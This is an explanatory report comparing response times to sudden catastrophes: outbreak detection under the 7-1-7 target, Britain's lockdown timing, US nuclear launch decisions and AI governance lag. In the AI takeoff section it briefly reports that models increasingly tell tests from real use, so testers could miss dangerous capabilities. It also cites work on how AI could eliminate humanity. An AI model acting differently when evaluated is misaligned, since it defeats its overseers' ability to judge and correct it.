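# Institutional response speed in sudden catastrophes and the case for setting norms before lock-in

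## What does it mean to respond too slowly to a catastrophe?

A response to a catastrophe is too slow when the people responsible need more time than the danger leaves them. Onset time is the time from the first detectable sign of a danger to the point after which nobody can prevent serious harm. Response time is the time an institution, such as a health ministry or a military command, needs to detect the danger, report it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. An institution can prevent the harm if its response time is shorter than the onset time and it picks the right measure, but if it takes longer, even a correct decision can only limit the damage.

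The comparison comes up in public health, nuclear weapons control and the governance of artificial intelligence. It is also the basis of an argument that societies should agree on some rules before events make an arrangement irreversible.

Whether a response is too slow depends on how fast the catastrophe develops. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Definition: Disaster* (2017) classifies earthquakes and flash floods as sudden-onset disasters, and drought, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as slow-onset ones. Epidemics can develop faster than that label suggests. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, 19 countries had reported cases. *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response of how the world handled the pandemic, gives a total of 118,000 reported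 cases in 114 countries by 11 March. That spread took six weeks, far longer than an earthquake, but it still outpaced the many governments that took no concerted action until March.

### The four stages of a response

Public health has the most exact version of the four stages because outbreaks leave dated records. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, asked officials in five countries to date the milestones of 41 health emergencies and identify what had caused delays. For a disease new to an area, emergence is the day the first known case developed symptoms. Detection is the day anyone first records the event, and notification is the day a health authority with the power to act first hears of it. The early response is complete when the authorities have finished up to seven tasks, including laboratory confirmation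 and infection control in clinics. The scheme doesn't record when authorities decided to act, an important omission because reviews of larger disasters have found much of the delay at that stage.

The most common obstacle to detection was low awareness or suspicion among health workers, which accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles the officials named. The choice of data also matters. *Hospital and Population-Based Evidence for COVID-19 Early Circulation*, a study of the outbreak in eastern France, dates its start in the Haut-Rhin department to the end of January 2020 and puts the earliest feasible local alert at about 4 February. The alert did not come until 3 March, probably because surveillance relied mainly on intensive-care wards and left out general practitioners and emergency units. Patients reach intensive care late in an illness, so intensive-care counts lag behind the outbreak.

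Outbreak reporting can fail because nobody sends a form or a network drops out, but people can also withhold reports deliberately. According to *Concealing Disease*, a study of reporting between 1996 and 2014, governments have economic and political incentives to hide an outbreak, and policy discussions largely ignore these incentives. The International Health Regulations, the binding treaty rules on outbreaks, give a country 48 hours to assess an urgent event and a further 24 to tell WHO if it might become an international emergency. Those deadlines do little good if the news never leaves the district. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* attributes a delay of several weeks in the global COVID-19 response to late local reporting.

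At the decision stage, delay usually comes from a demand for certainty. Jeff Da Costa, a hydrometeorology researcher at the University of Reading, and colleagues reconstructed the days before the July 2021 floods in Luxembourg, the country's most damaging disaster on record. Forecasts had shown a high probability of extreme rain and flooding, in some cases a week ahead. But under Luxembourg's procedures, agencies had no authority to act until formal thresholds were crossed. Preventive action would achieve the most when taken furthest ahead, but forecasts are least certain then, so acting early means acting under uncertainty.

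Other cases show the same pattern of waiting. The Independent Panel concluded that in February 2020 "wait and see" seemed to most governments the less burdensome choice. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* reports that expert reviews after both SARS and COVID-19 identified waiting for "sufficient" evidence as the mistake. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues describe decision-makers facing armed conflict who ask for more data while mandates and triggers for action stay unclear. The record probably makes the signals look clearer than they were, because inquiries follow disasters, not warnings that came to nothing. Da Costa grants that thresholds are useful because they settle who is in command and prevent needless disruption.

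Lack of money and supplies holds up implementation. Slow release of resources was the most common obstacle to response in the five-country study, followed by laboratory delays and shortages of protective equipment and other countermeasures. In early February 2020, the head of WHO warned of four-to-six-month delays in the supply of masks and protective suits, which no cabinet could have eliminated by decision alone.

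*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper on AI-driven robots, proposes a test for distinguishing a response from an announcement. A response must change an enforceable duty, open a formal regulatory review, activate a funded programme or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By that test, WHO's declaration of 30 January was an announcement, and in many countries the response began in March.

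The stages need not happen in sequence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes similar stages for AI incidents (detect, understand, decide, intervene) and notes that automatic limits can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the problem. Some safeguards block a hazardous action even when no one has detected a danger. Where such measures exist, adding up the four stages overstates the response time.

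### The arithmetic of exponential growth

Many dangers grow by doubling, and then the time left depends on how large the danger already is when someone notices it. Something that doubles every T days and measures N₀ at the moment of notice will measure N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days. Setting that equal to the critical size, beyond which control fails, and solving for t gives:

time left = doubling time × log₂(critical size ÷ size when noticed)

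The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two sizes is the number of doublings between them. If a health service notices a danger at 1,000 units and loses control at 1,000,000, the danger has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. The service therefore has about 40 days to respond if the danger doubles every four days, but only about 10 if it doubles daily.

Suppose that reporting, deciding and acting take two weeks in total. In the slower case, the response arrives when the danger has reached about 11,000 units, well short of the limit. In the faster case, it arrives four days after control has failed. To respond in time in the faster case, the service would have had to notice the danger at about 61 units instead of 1,000.

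Slowing a danger's growth can add far more response time than detecting it earlier. Noticing it at 100 units instead of 1,000 adds about 3.3 doublings, which is 13 days if it doubles every four days and just over 3 if it doubles daily. Lengthening the doubling time from four days to eight turns 40 days into 80. Social distancing gave people more time in this way in 2020, before anyone had a vaccine.

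Most people badly underestimate exponential growth. In an experiment reported in *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how far an infection would spread. One group was told that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and its median guess was 15,000 cases, when the right answer was close to a million. A second group was told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth, and its median guess was 256,000, closer but still far too low. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that people tended to picture cases rising in a straight line, and that correcting this error raised support for distancing. An official who makes the same error will overestimate how long they can safely wait.

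The formula assumes a constant doubling time and a known critical size. Real outbreaks slow as people change their behaviour or become immune, and the critical size is often clear only afterwards. The formula is therefore a good guide to how quickly time runs out, but it is poor at predicting the date when an outbreak will reach the critical size.

### Outbreaks, nuclear alarms and AI takeoff

Authorities usually have days or weeks to respond to an outbreak, and the warning becomes clearer as new cases appear. A mistaken response is costly but largely reversible. A government can reopen a border it closed unnecessarily, though it cannot give back the lost wages. This reversibility supports the Independent Panel's view that authorities should assume a new respiratory pathogen spreads between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise.

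A nuclear alarm reverses almost all of this. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes less, so all four stages must happen within minutes. Leaders have no growth curve to read. The warning may come from faulty equipment, and a leader who launches in error cannot call the missiles back. Acting on suspicion is sound advice for an outbreak, but here it could start a nuclear war.

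AI takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a fast takeoff would take months or less. Researchers can only forecast when it would begin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The warning could also be poor. They report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

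Some mistaken responses to AI are easier to undo than others. A company that needlessly pauses a training run can resume it, though it loses some money and market position. A badly designed law may be harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues describe this as half of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. When a response comes late, switching off a system may prevent further damage, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, without reversing what people and other software have already done with its outputs. The shutdown can also cause serious disruption where hospitals or banks have come to depend on the system.

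Responding faster suits dangers where acting on a false alarm does little harm, but it is reckless where acting on one can kill millions.

### Norms, windows and the pacing problem

A norm is a shared rule of conduct, whether a treaty, a law, a professional standard or an unwritten expectation. A window is the period when an action or agreement is still possible and would change the outcome. Outbreak containment has such a window. Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, that rapid containment may be feasible in the earliest phase, before a virus spreads widely. After that, countries must manage outbreaks within their own communities.

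It can become too late to agree on a rule while there is still time to act, because parties who already profit from an arrangement have less reason to bargain over it. In the extreme case, the chance to agree ends with lock-in, an event that leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely for some feature of society.

Technology can also change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it, which Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) call the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Andrew Askland's introduction to the book uses privacy as an example. Legislators write rules for existing information technology, but when the technology changes, the wording no longer fits, leaving some activities under obsolete rules and others under none.

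AI is a newer case. Several governance schemes apply extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not measure. Bengio and colleagues contrast the monthly pace at which the best systems improve with the years that major legislation typically takes. Even small provisions can be slow. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) gives examples from United States federal law that took between 435 and 664 days from proposal to enactment, including a training programme for procurement staff.

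Despite the pacing problem, new technologies are subject to existing law. Criminal law, contract law and negligence law already apply to AI companies, though how well they fit is unsettled. The pacing problem also does not imply that legislators should always move sooner, because early rules rest on limited knowledge of a technology's effects. This is one side of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

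### Reacting quickly and settling rules in advance

Reacting quickly once a danger appears and setting rules before it appears are separate tasks, though writers on catastrophe often conflate them. A town may have a fast fire brigade but a weak building code, or the reverse.

Much of the speed of the early COVID-19 vaccine effort came from work finished years before. After the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO and its partners developed principles for sharing data and better ways to run trials during an emergency. In 2017 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations began funding early vaccine research, and by 20 January 2020, with fewer than 600 known COVID-19 cases in the world, it was already sponsoring vaccine candidates.

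Advance rules can also prepare people for the wrong event. Many European governments rewrote their pandemic plans after the 2009 influenza pandemic. Rietveld and colleagues point out that some of those plans advised against mask-wearing and border closures, which became common in 2020.

The distinction matters most when the dispute is about who should hold power or what they may do with it. A government could detect an AI takeoff on the first day and convene officials by the second, yet still have no accepted answer to who may control the resulting systems, and reacting faster would not provide one. Evidence that institutions are slow therefore supports quicker detection, standing authority and full stockpiles. The case for agreeing on norms before lock-in also needs reasons to think that the parties will bargain on better terms beforehand, and that the bargain will hold once one of them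 has the power to break it.

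## How fast are outbreaks detected and answered, and what does delay cost?

Health ministries can measure their speed against a shared standard, the 7-1-7 target. A country meets it by detecting an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifying the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and completing an early response within seven days of notification. Resolve to Save Lives, a non-profit public health organisation, proposed the target in 2021, and WHO has since added it to its work programme.

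The early response consists of seven tasks: sending investigators, assessing the risk, obtaining laboratory confirmation, treating patients safely, starting countermeasures such as vaccination, informing the public and setting up a coordinating body. Several of these tasks only have to begin within the week, so a country can meet the target and still lose control of the outbreak. If cases double every four days, roughly the pace of COVID-19 in Britain in mid-March 2020, they grow about thirteenfold in the fifteen days the target allows.

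### How often countries meet the target

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) analysed 148 outbreaks in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas and found that about 28 per cent met the whole 7-1-7 target. Countries detected 62 per cent of the outbreaks in time and notified 75 per cent in time, but completed the early response on schedule in only 47 per cent. An earlier five-country study by Bochner and colleagues found a similar result, with 27 per cent of 41 emergencies meeting the whole target. If success at one stage had no bearing on success at the next, only about 22 per cent of the 148 outbreaks would have met the whole target. The actual figure of 28 per cent suggests that a health system slow at one stage tends to be slow at others.

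The 7-1-7 Alliance, which helps countries adopt the 7-1-7 target, counted 505 causes of delay, 227 of them during the early response. Lack of resources caused delays in 30 per cent of outbreaks, low awareness or suspicion among health workers in 28 per cent, and laboratory confirmation in 27 per cent. Most failures of suspicion happen in primary care, according to the Alliance's *7‑1‑7 bottleneck insights*, and they are more than twice as common as any other cause of late detection. Early delays also hold up later tasks, because officials can't choose a vaccine or tell the public what to avoid until they know the pathogen.

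Speed also varied with the disease. Countries met the whole target in 42 per cent of outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola, but in only 21 per cent of cholera outbreaks and 18 per cent of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases. The Alliance attributes the better results to attention and investment. Staff facing cholera were nine times as likely as staff facing other diseases to report a shortage of diagnostic supplies, even though cholera is old and well understood.

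Five country studies published in 2026 covered 1,680 outbreaks in total, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). The country figures in that summary add up to only 1,660 because it lists 1,415 outbreaks for Thailand instead of the 1,435 that Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) counted in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. Thailand accounts for 85 per cent of the outbreaks, so any pooled average would mostly describe Thailand.

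The other studies are much smaller. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) covered 134 events in Liberia, about three-fifths of them mpox. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026) covered 58 events in Cambodia. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026) covered 18 in South Sudan, including five among animals.

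| Outbreaks studied | Number | Met whole target | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response complete in 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries (2023) | 41 | 27% | 54% | 71% | 49% |
| 18 countries (2025) | 148 | 28% | 62% | 75% | 47% |
| Cambodia (2026) | 58 | 48% | 62% | 88% | 86% |
| Liberia (2026) | 134 | 43% | 71% | 98% | 59% |
| South Sudan (2026) | 18 | 44% | 50% | 91% | 56% |
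| Thailand (2026) | 1,435 | 50% | 85% | 73% | 83% |

The 2026 results look better than the earlier ones, but the comparison is weak. About two-thirds of the Thai events were single cases, which are easier to deal with than a spreading outbreak. The percentages for Thailand and South Sudan also leave out events with missing dates. Thai officials had recorded every date for only 827 events, of which 410 met the whole target. If all the events with missing dates had failed to meet it, the Thai success rate would be 29 per cent instead of 50. That assumption is too harsh, but slow responses may well be more poorly recorded. Only 7 of the 39 events in Thai hotels had complete dates, and at most one of those met the target. In South Sudan, only nine outbreaks had complete dates, and four of those met the target.

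The countries were slow at different stages. Cambodian teams usually completed their response within days, but detection was late in more than a third of events and in one case took 149 days. Liberian officials reported almost every event within a day but then ran short of money, transport and laboratory results. Delays also occurred in Cambodia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia because patients sought care late, and a ministry can do little about that once an outbreak has begun.

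Legal deadlines seem to help only after an outbreak is detected, because a reporting deadline starts when a doctor suspects the disease. Thai law requires officials to report 13 especially dangerous diseases within three hours and investigate them within twelve. Watakulsin and colleagues found that officials detected only about seven in ten events involving dangerous or emerging diseases within a week, but notified about nine in ten on time and responded on time to nearly all of them.

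Practice may matter as much as law. The Alliance's summary of the fifth study reports that Zambia met the whole target in 60 per cent of cholera events, compared with 33 per cent of events involving mpox and unfamiliar hazards. Cholera was among the slowest diseases in the 18-country analysis, so the disease itself does not seem to explain Zambia's better results. The summary recommends applying the lessons of Zambia's cholera responses to other diseases.

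### A fast response in Uganda

In May 2026 Uganda met every part of the target against Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 May as the date of the first case to cross from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A Congolese patient entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. That day a community leader alerted the head of the health service, who is also the authority responsible for acting. Detection therefore took six days and notification less than one. Officials named an incident commander within three hours of laboratory confirmation and completed the last early response task on 16 May. By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported.

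The reviewers credited strong leadership, stockpiles already in place and staff with experience of earlier Ebola outbreaks. They also found weaknesses that could have made Uganda miss the target. Health workers were slow to suspect Ebola because patients lacked the classic bleeding, and one border post did no routine screening after 6 p.m. The six days to detection also count only from when the virus first crossed into Uganda from an outbreak in Congo's Ituri province. Two neighbours can therefore have very different records in the same epidemic, and the virus has more time to spread undetected if the slower country has it first.

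Meeting the target should limit an outbreak, but the direct evidence for this is mostly success stories. Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread* credits a dedicated team and quick funding with ending a cholera outbreak in South Sudan after six confirmed cases and no reported deaths. The author is an executive at Resolve to Save Lives, and the examples come from a series called "Epidemics That Didn't Happen". Such a collection leaves out prompt responses that failed and outbreaks that would have died out anyway. A better estimate of the harm caused by delay has to compare the same epidemic under two timetables, which in practice requires a model.

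### Britain's response in early 2020

The best-known attempt to estimate the harm from delay concerns the first COVID-19 wave in England. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London and a member of SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group in the crisis, described the early weeks to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). Ferguson has a stake in the account because his own models were part of the events, but much of it concerns dated documents.

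On 11 February 2020 Ferguson's group at Imperial published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die. The government's modelling committee did not report such estimates until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable results from several independent groups. SAGE then adopted the Imperial estimate as its "reasonable worst case". Planners regard a worst case as unlikely, and Ferguson suspects that the label encouraged a gradual response.

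The official risk rating had a similar weakness, because it measured only the current risk of infection in Britain. So on 21 February the government's advisers on respiratory viruses still favoured a rating of "moderate", nine days after Ferguson had said on national radio that the world was in the early stages of a lethal pandemic. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, later called February 2020 "a lost month" (quoted in RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives*, 2025).

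England recorded its first Covid-19 death on 5 March 2020. A week later the government told people with a fever or persistent cough to isolate. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear that cases were several times higher than earlier estimates and that hospitals might not cope. SAGE nonetheless agreed unanimously that day that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. On 16 March the government advised household quarantine and social distancing, and Ferguson's group published a report calling suppression the only viable strategy. A mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March.

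The reversal came partly from a change in the question. Before 2020, British plans had assumed, sometimes implicitly, that doctors would ration care severely if a pandemic filled the hospitals. Ferguson thinks SAGE might have recommended suppression sooner if ministers had told it at the outset that patient numbers had to stay within hospital capacity. He adds that neither SAGE nor, as far as he could judge, the government ever formally compared the costs of over-reacting with those of under-reacting.

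### Where the figure of 23,000 deaths comes from

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Module 2 Report* on these decisions on 20 November 2025. In an accompanying statement, Hallett said the evidence suggested that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent. She accepted that by 23 March governments had no choice but to lock down, though she said their own acts and omissions had put them in that position.

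The estimate comes from an Imperial College model described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The model divides the population of each English health region by age and stage of infection, then follows the sick through hospitals and care homes. The researchers fitted it to records of deaths, admissions, test results and antibody surveys, letting the transmission rate change on the dates of major policy changes. They then reran the model with different dates for those policy changes.

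In the model, locking down one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). That interval implies a saving of about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. Locking down one week later would have raised deaths to an estimated 132,800.

These results come from a model that omits spread between regions and separate households, and treats all the care homes in a region as a single sector. It also assumes that people would have cut their contacts just as sharply a week earlier, when far fewer had died, an assumption nobody can check. The count stops on 1 July, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came sooner. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not suggest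 Britain's toll for the whole pandemic, some 227,000 deaths, would have been lower.

A simpler calculation gives a larger saving. Ferguson's retrospective estimate is that the epidemic doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. By the doubling formula, infections then grow in a week by a factor of between

2^(7/4.2) ≈ 3.2 and 2^(7/3.7) ≈ 3.7.

If deaths had fallen in proportion, moving every measure a week earlier would have cut deaths from 48,600 to between 13,100 and 15,300, a reduction of about 70 per cent. A separate model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives a similar result, with 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June.

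Care homes probably explain much of the difference between that and the Imperial result. They accounted for about 28 per cent of deaths, and Knock and colleagues estimate that infections in them kept rising after lockdown had cut transmission elsewhere. Once the virus was inside a home, close contact between staff and residents spread it, however many times it had been introduced. In the model, even halving contact between residents and the general population made little difference to care-home deaths. If, as an extreme case, an earlier lockdown had prevented no care-home deaths while other deaths fell in line with the doubling formula, the total would have been between 23,000 and 24,600, close to the model's 25,600.

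Immunity also makes the formula less accurate where an epidemic is well advanced. London's outbreak began about two weeks before most of the country's, and by December 2020 the virus had infected an estimated 22 per cent of Londoners. In the later-lockdown scenario, deaths roughly doubled in London, while in the North East and Yorkshire they multiplied by about 3.5, as the formula predicts. The regional estimates are very uncertain, but this is the pattern one would expect if immunity was beginning to slow the spread in London.

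### The dispute over the estimate

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* challenged the statement in the Inquiry's executive summary that modelling had "established" the 48 per cent reduction. It objected that the word overstated how confident anyone could be in the figure. The regulator had also learned from Ferguson that the modellers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, whereas the summary attributed the whole reduction to the lockdown.

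In the modelled timetable, voluntary measures begin on 9 March and lockdown on 16 March, but the government did not know how many cases the country had until around 13 March. Ministers could not have followed this timetable just by deciding faster on the information they had. They would also have needed better surveillance or a willingness to act on poorer data, so the 23,000 deaths are partly due to late detection.

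Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive", and noted that the main report more cautiously says an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He did not accept that the correction weakened the Inquiry's conclusion on timing, which rested on all the written and oral evidence. He also pointed out that Knock and colleagues' paper did not make clear that the voluntary measures were also moved.

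Other critics reject the conclusion itself. David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University Business School, argued in UnHerd (2025) that the Inquiry had ignored studies comparing many countries. One meta-analysis found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. Another study found no sign that countries that imposed lockdowns earlier had fewer excess deaths. Paton also cites the statistician Simon Wood, who calculated that infections in England were already falling before each national lockdown. He points as well to Sweden, which relied largely on voluntary measures and had one of the lowest rates of excess death in western Europe.

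Some of this evidence measures the effect of stricter rules, not of earlier action. An average effect of 3 per cent for compulsory rules, compared with looser ones, does not rule out a much larger effect from introducing the whole package of measures, including voluntary ones, earlier in a fast-growing epidemic. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Governments often locked down because their outbreaks were already severe, so strict rules and high death rates can appear together even where the rules saved lives.

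Wood's result is a more direct challenge, because Knock and colleagues found that only national lockdown consistently stopped the epidemic growing. If Wood is right, voluntary restraint had already stopped the growth, and the lockdown deserves less credit. Timing would still matter, because the same restraint a week earlier would have begun when the epidemic was much smaller. The Inquiry says that if the advisory measures had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

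Paton is right that the Inquiry never weighed the harms of lockdown against its benefits, and the figure of 23,000 excludes lost schooling and income. But starting earlier would not necessarily have increased those harms. In the separate model, acting a week earlier cuts the time England needed to spend in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Overall, the evidence supports the view that a week's delay in March 2020 caused deaths, probably thousands and perhaps tens of thousands. It is too weak to support a single number, or to show how many of those deaths a compulsory lockdown alone would have prevented.

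### Delays built into procedure

Some delays occur even when every official follows the rules. Pfizer and BioNTech applied for US emergency authorisation of their COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called a public meeting of its outside vaccine advisers for 10 December and authorised the vaccine on 11 December, three weeks after the application. Federal rules normally require at least 15 days' public notice of such a meeting. Britain's regulator, whose advisers met in private, authorised the same vaccine on 2 December.

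FDA reviewers used the notice period to analyse the trial data themselves, but the notice requirement meant that the advisers could hardly have met before early December, however quickly the reviewers worked. About 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day at the time. Earlier authorisation would have prevented only a small share of those deaths, because the first doses were few and took about two weeks to give protection. The open meeting also gave the public a reason to trust the decision, in a country that had rushed out a swine flu vaccine in 1976 for an epidemic that never came.

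Poorer health systems wait longer for ordinary approvals. Officials in South Sudan told Lako and colleagues that funding for an outbreak response sometimes took two weeks to arrive, twice the time the 7-1-7 target allows for the whole early response. In Uganda, dependence on central emergency stocks delayed the start of emergency procurement even in the successful response of 2026. Such steps exist to prevent waste or theft, and the delays they cause do little harm in a normal month but a great deal while an outbreak is doubling every few days.

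### International rules and the 100 Days Mission

Governments have tried to shorten these delays by treaty. The amended International Health Regulations came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. They keep the existing deadlines for reporting outbreaks and add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", which the head of WHO can declare when an international emergency threatens to become a pandemic or already is one. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so they do not bind it. WHO can now raise an alarm quickly, as it did on 17 May 2026, when it declared an international emergency over the Bundibugyo outbreak two days after Uganda and Congo announced it.

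The WHO Pandemic Agreement is less advanced. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted it on 20 May 2025 but left the hardest part of the negotiation to an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the proposal, countries would promptly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make in a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before they share samples that others will turn into products, while several richer countries worry about the burden on their drug companies.

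The agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only once 60 countries have ratified it. The Assembly aimed to adopt the annex at its May 2026 session, and negotiators were still working on the text at the start of that year. Adoption of the main text in 2025 therefore placed no new legal duty on any government, and under Liu's test it counts as an announcement rather than a response.

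The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 backed in 2021, aims to have safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. It has no legal force. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations leads the work on vaccines. For COVID-19, Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released.

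Bundibugyo virus shows that meeting the goal is still far from routine. Scientists identified the virus in 2007 and it caused another outbreak in 2012, but no licensed vaccine against it existed when it returned in 2026. Kayiwa and colleagues report that WHO was still leading work to rank candidate vaccines and treatments, though early evidence suggested that vaccines against a related Ebola virus might give partial protection.

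Even a vaccine delivered on the hundredth day would come too late to contain a fast epidemic on its own. If cases doubled every four days unchecked, they would double 25 times by then, turning one case into more than 30 million. Until the vaccine arrives, control depends on the work that 7-1-7 measures, such as recognising an unusual fever at a clinic and keeping laboratories supplied to test for it.

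## How are nuclear decisions made when there are only minutes?

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The president may take advice but, according to the Congressional Research Service, needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The procedure dates from the Cold War, when planners wanted to be able to retaliate before a surprise attack destroyed the means to do so. Much less is publicly known about Russian procedures.

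Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for the US command system as "always/never". The weapons must always launch when the president orders it, and must never launch by accident or without that order. The two demands conflict most when time is short, because every check against a mistaken launch leaves less time to carry out a valid order.

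### From detection to a presidential order

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of US launch procedures, set out the steps in a US launch decision in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). They begin when Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
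| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call available advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on possible responses |
| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and the president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses a response and gives an identifying code |
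| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has about seven minutes to decide. If the order came three minutes later, some missiles could still be in their silos when the first warheads arrived. The seven-minute figure is consistent with an estimate of under ten minutes that the Congressional Research Service attributes to some analysts.

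Missiles from a submarine near the coast could strike 10 to 15 minutes after launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), a group that campaigns for lower alert levels. On Blair's timetable, they could land while the president was still deliberating, or at worst as the briefing ended. Such an attack could also destroy many of the command posts and ground sensors that the rest of the sequence depends on.

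*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, argues that officials would go back and forth between assessing the situation and weighing responses rather than move straight towards launch, and that a president can always decline to fire. The seventeen minutes therefore apply to only one option, launching before the attack lands. A president who does not launch by then can still retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

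### Why missiles in silos create pressure to decide early

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) traces the policy to each side's fear during the Cold War that a first strike with thousands of weapons would destroy its bombers and missiles on the ground.

The pressure to decide early comes mainly from missiles in silos. An enemy knows where the silos are and the missiles cannot be moved to safety, so a president who believes a warning must either fire them or risk losing them. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, whereas bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. Submarines on patrol can wait because they are very hard to find. In Blair's sequence, they start firing only 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already exploded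 on US soil.

That pressure depends on the size of the attack. Chambers and colleagues point out that if an enemy aimed at only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, and they consider such a strike extremely unlikely. The United States has also reduced the warheads on each land-based missile to one, so an attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy one, which makes the silos a poor target.

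Analysts disagree about whether the United States depends on launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it, and the Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* stresses that the missiles can be launched only on a presidential order. Other analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service argue that it was the leading option during the Cold War and that engineers built the command system for it. Both accounts may be right, because policy can leave a president free to wait even when the procedure and the short time available favour an early order.

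### The American false alarms of 1979

Warning systems often produce doubtful signals, and nearly all of them go no further than the duty officers. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers hold the lowest to compare sensor data. In 1979 they held 78 of these about possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those two years reached the middle level, which brings in senior commanders. The highest level includes the president, and nobody had called a conference at that level by October 1980.

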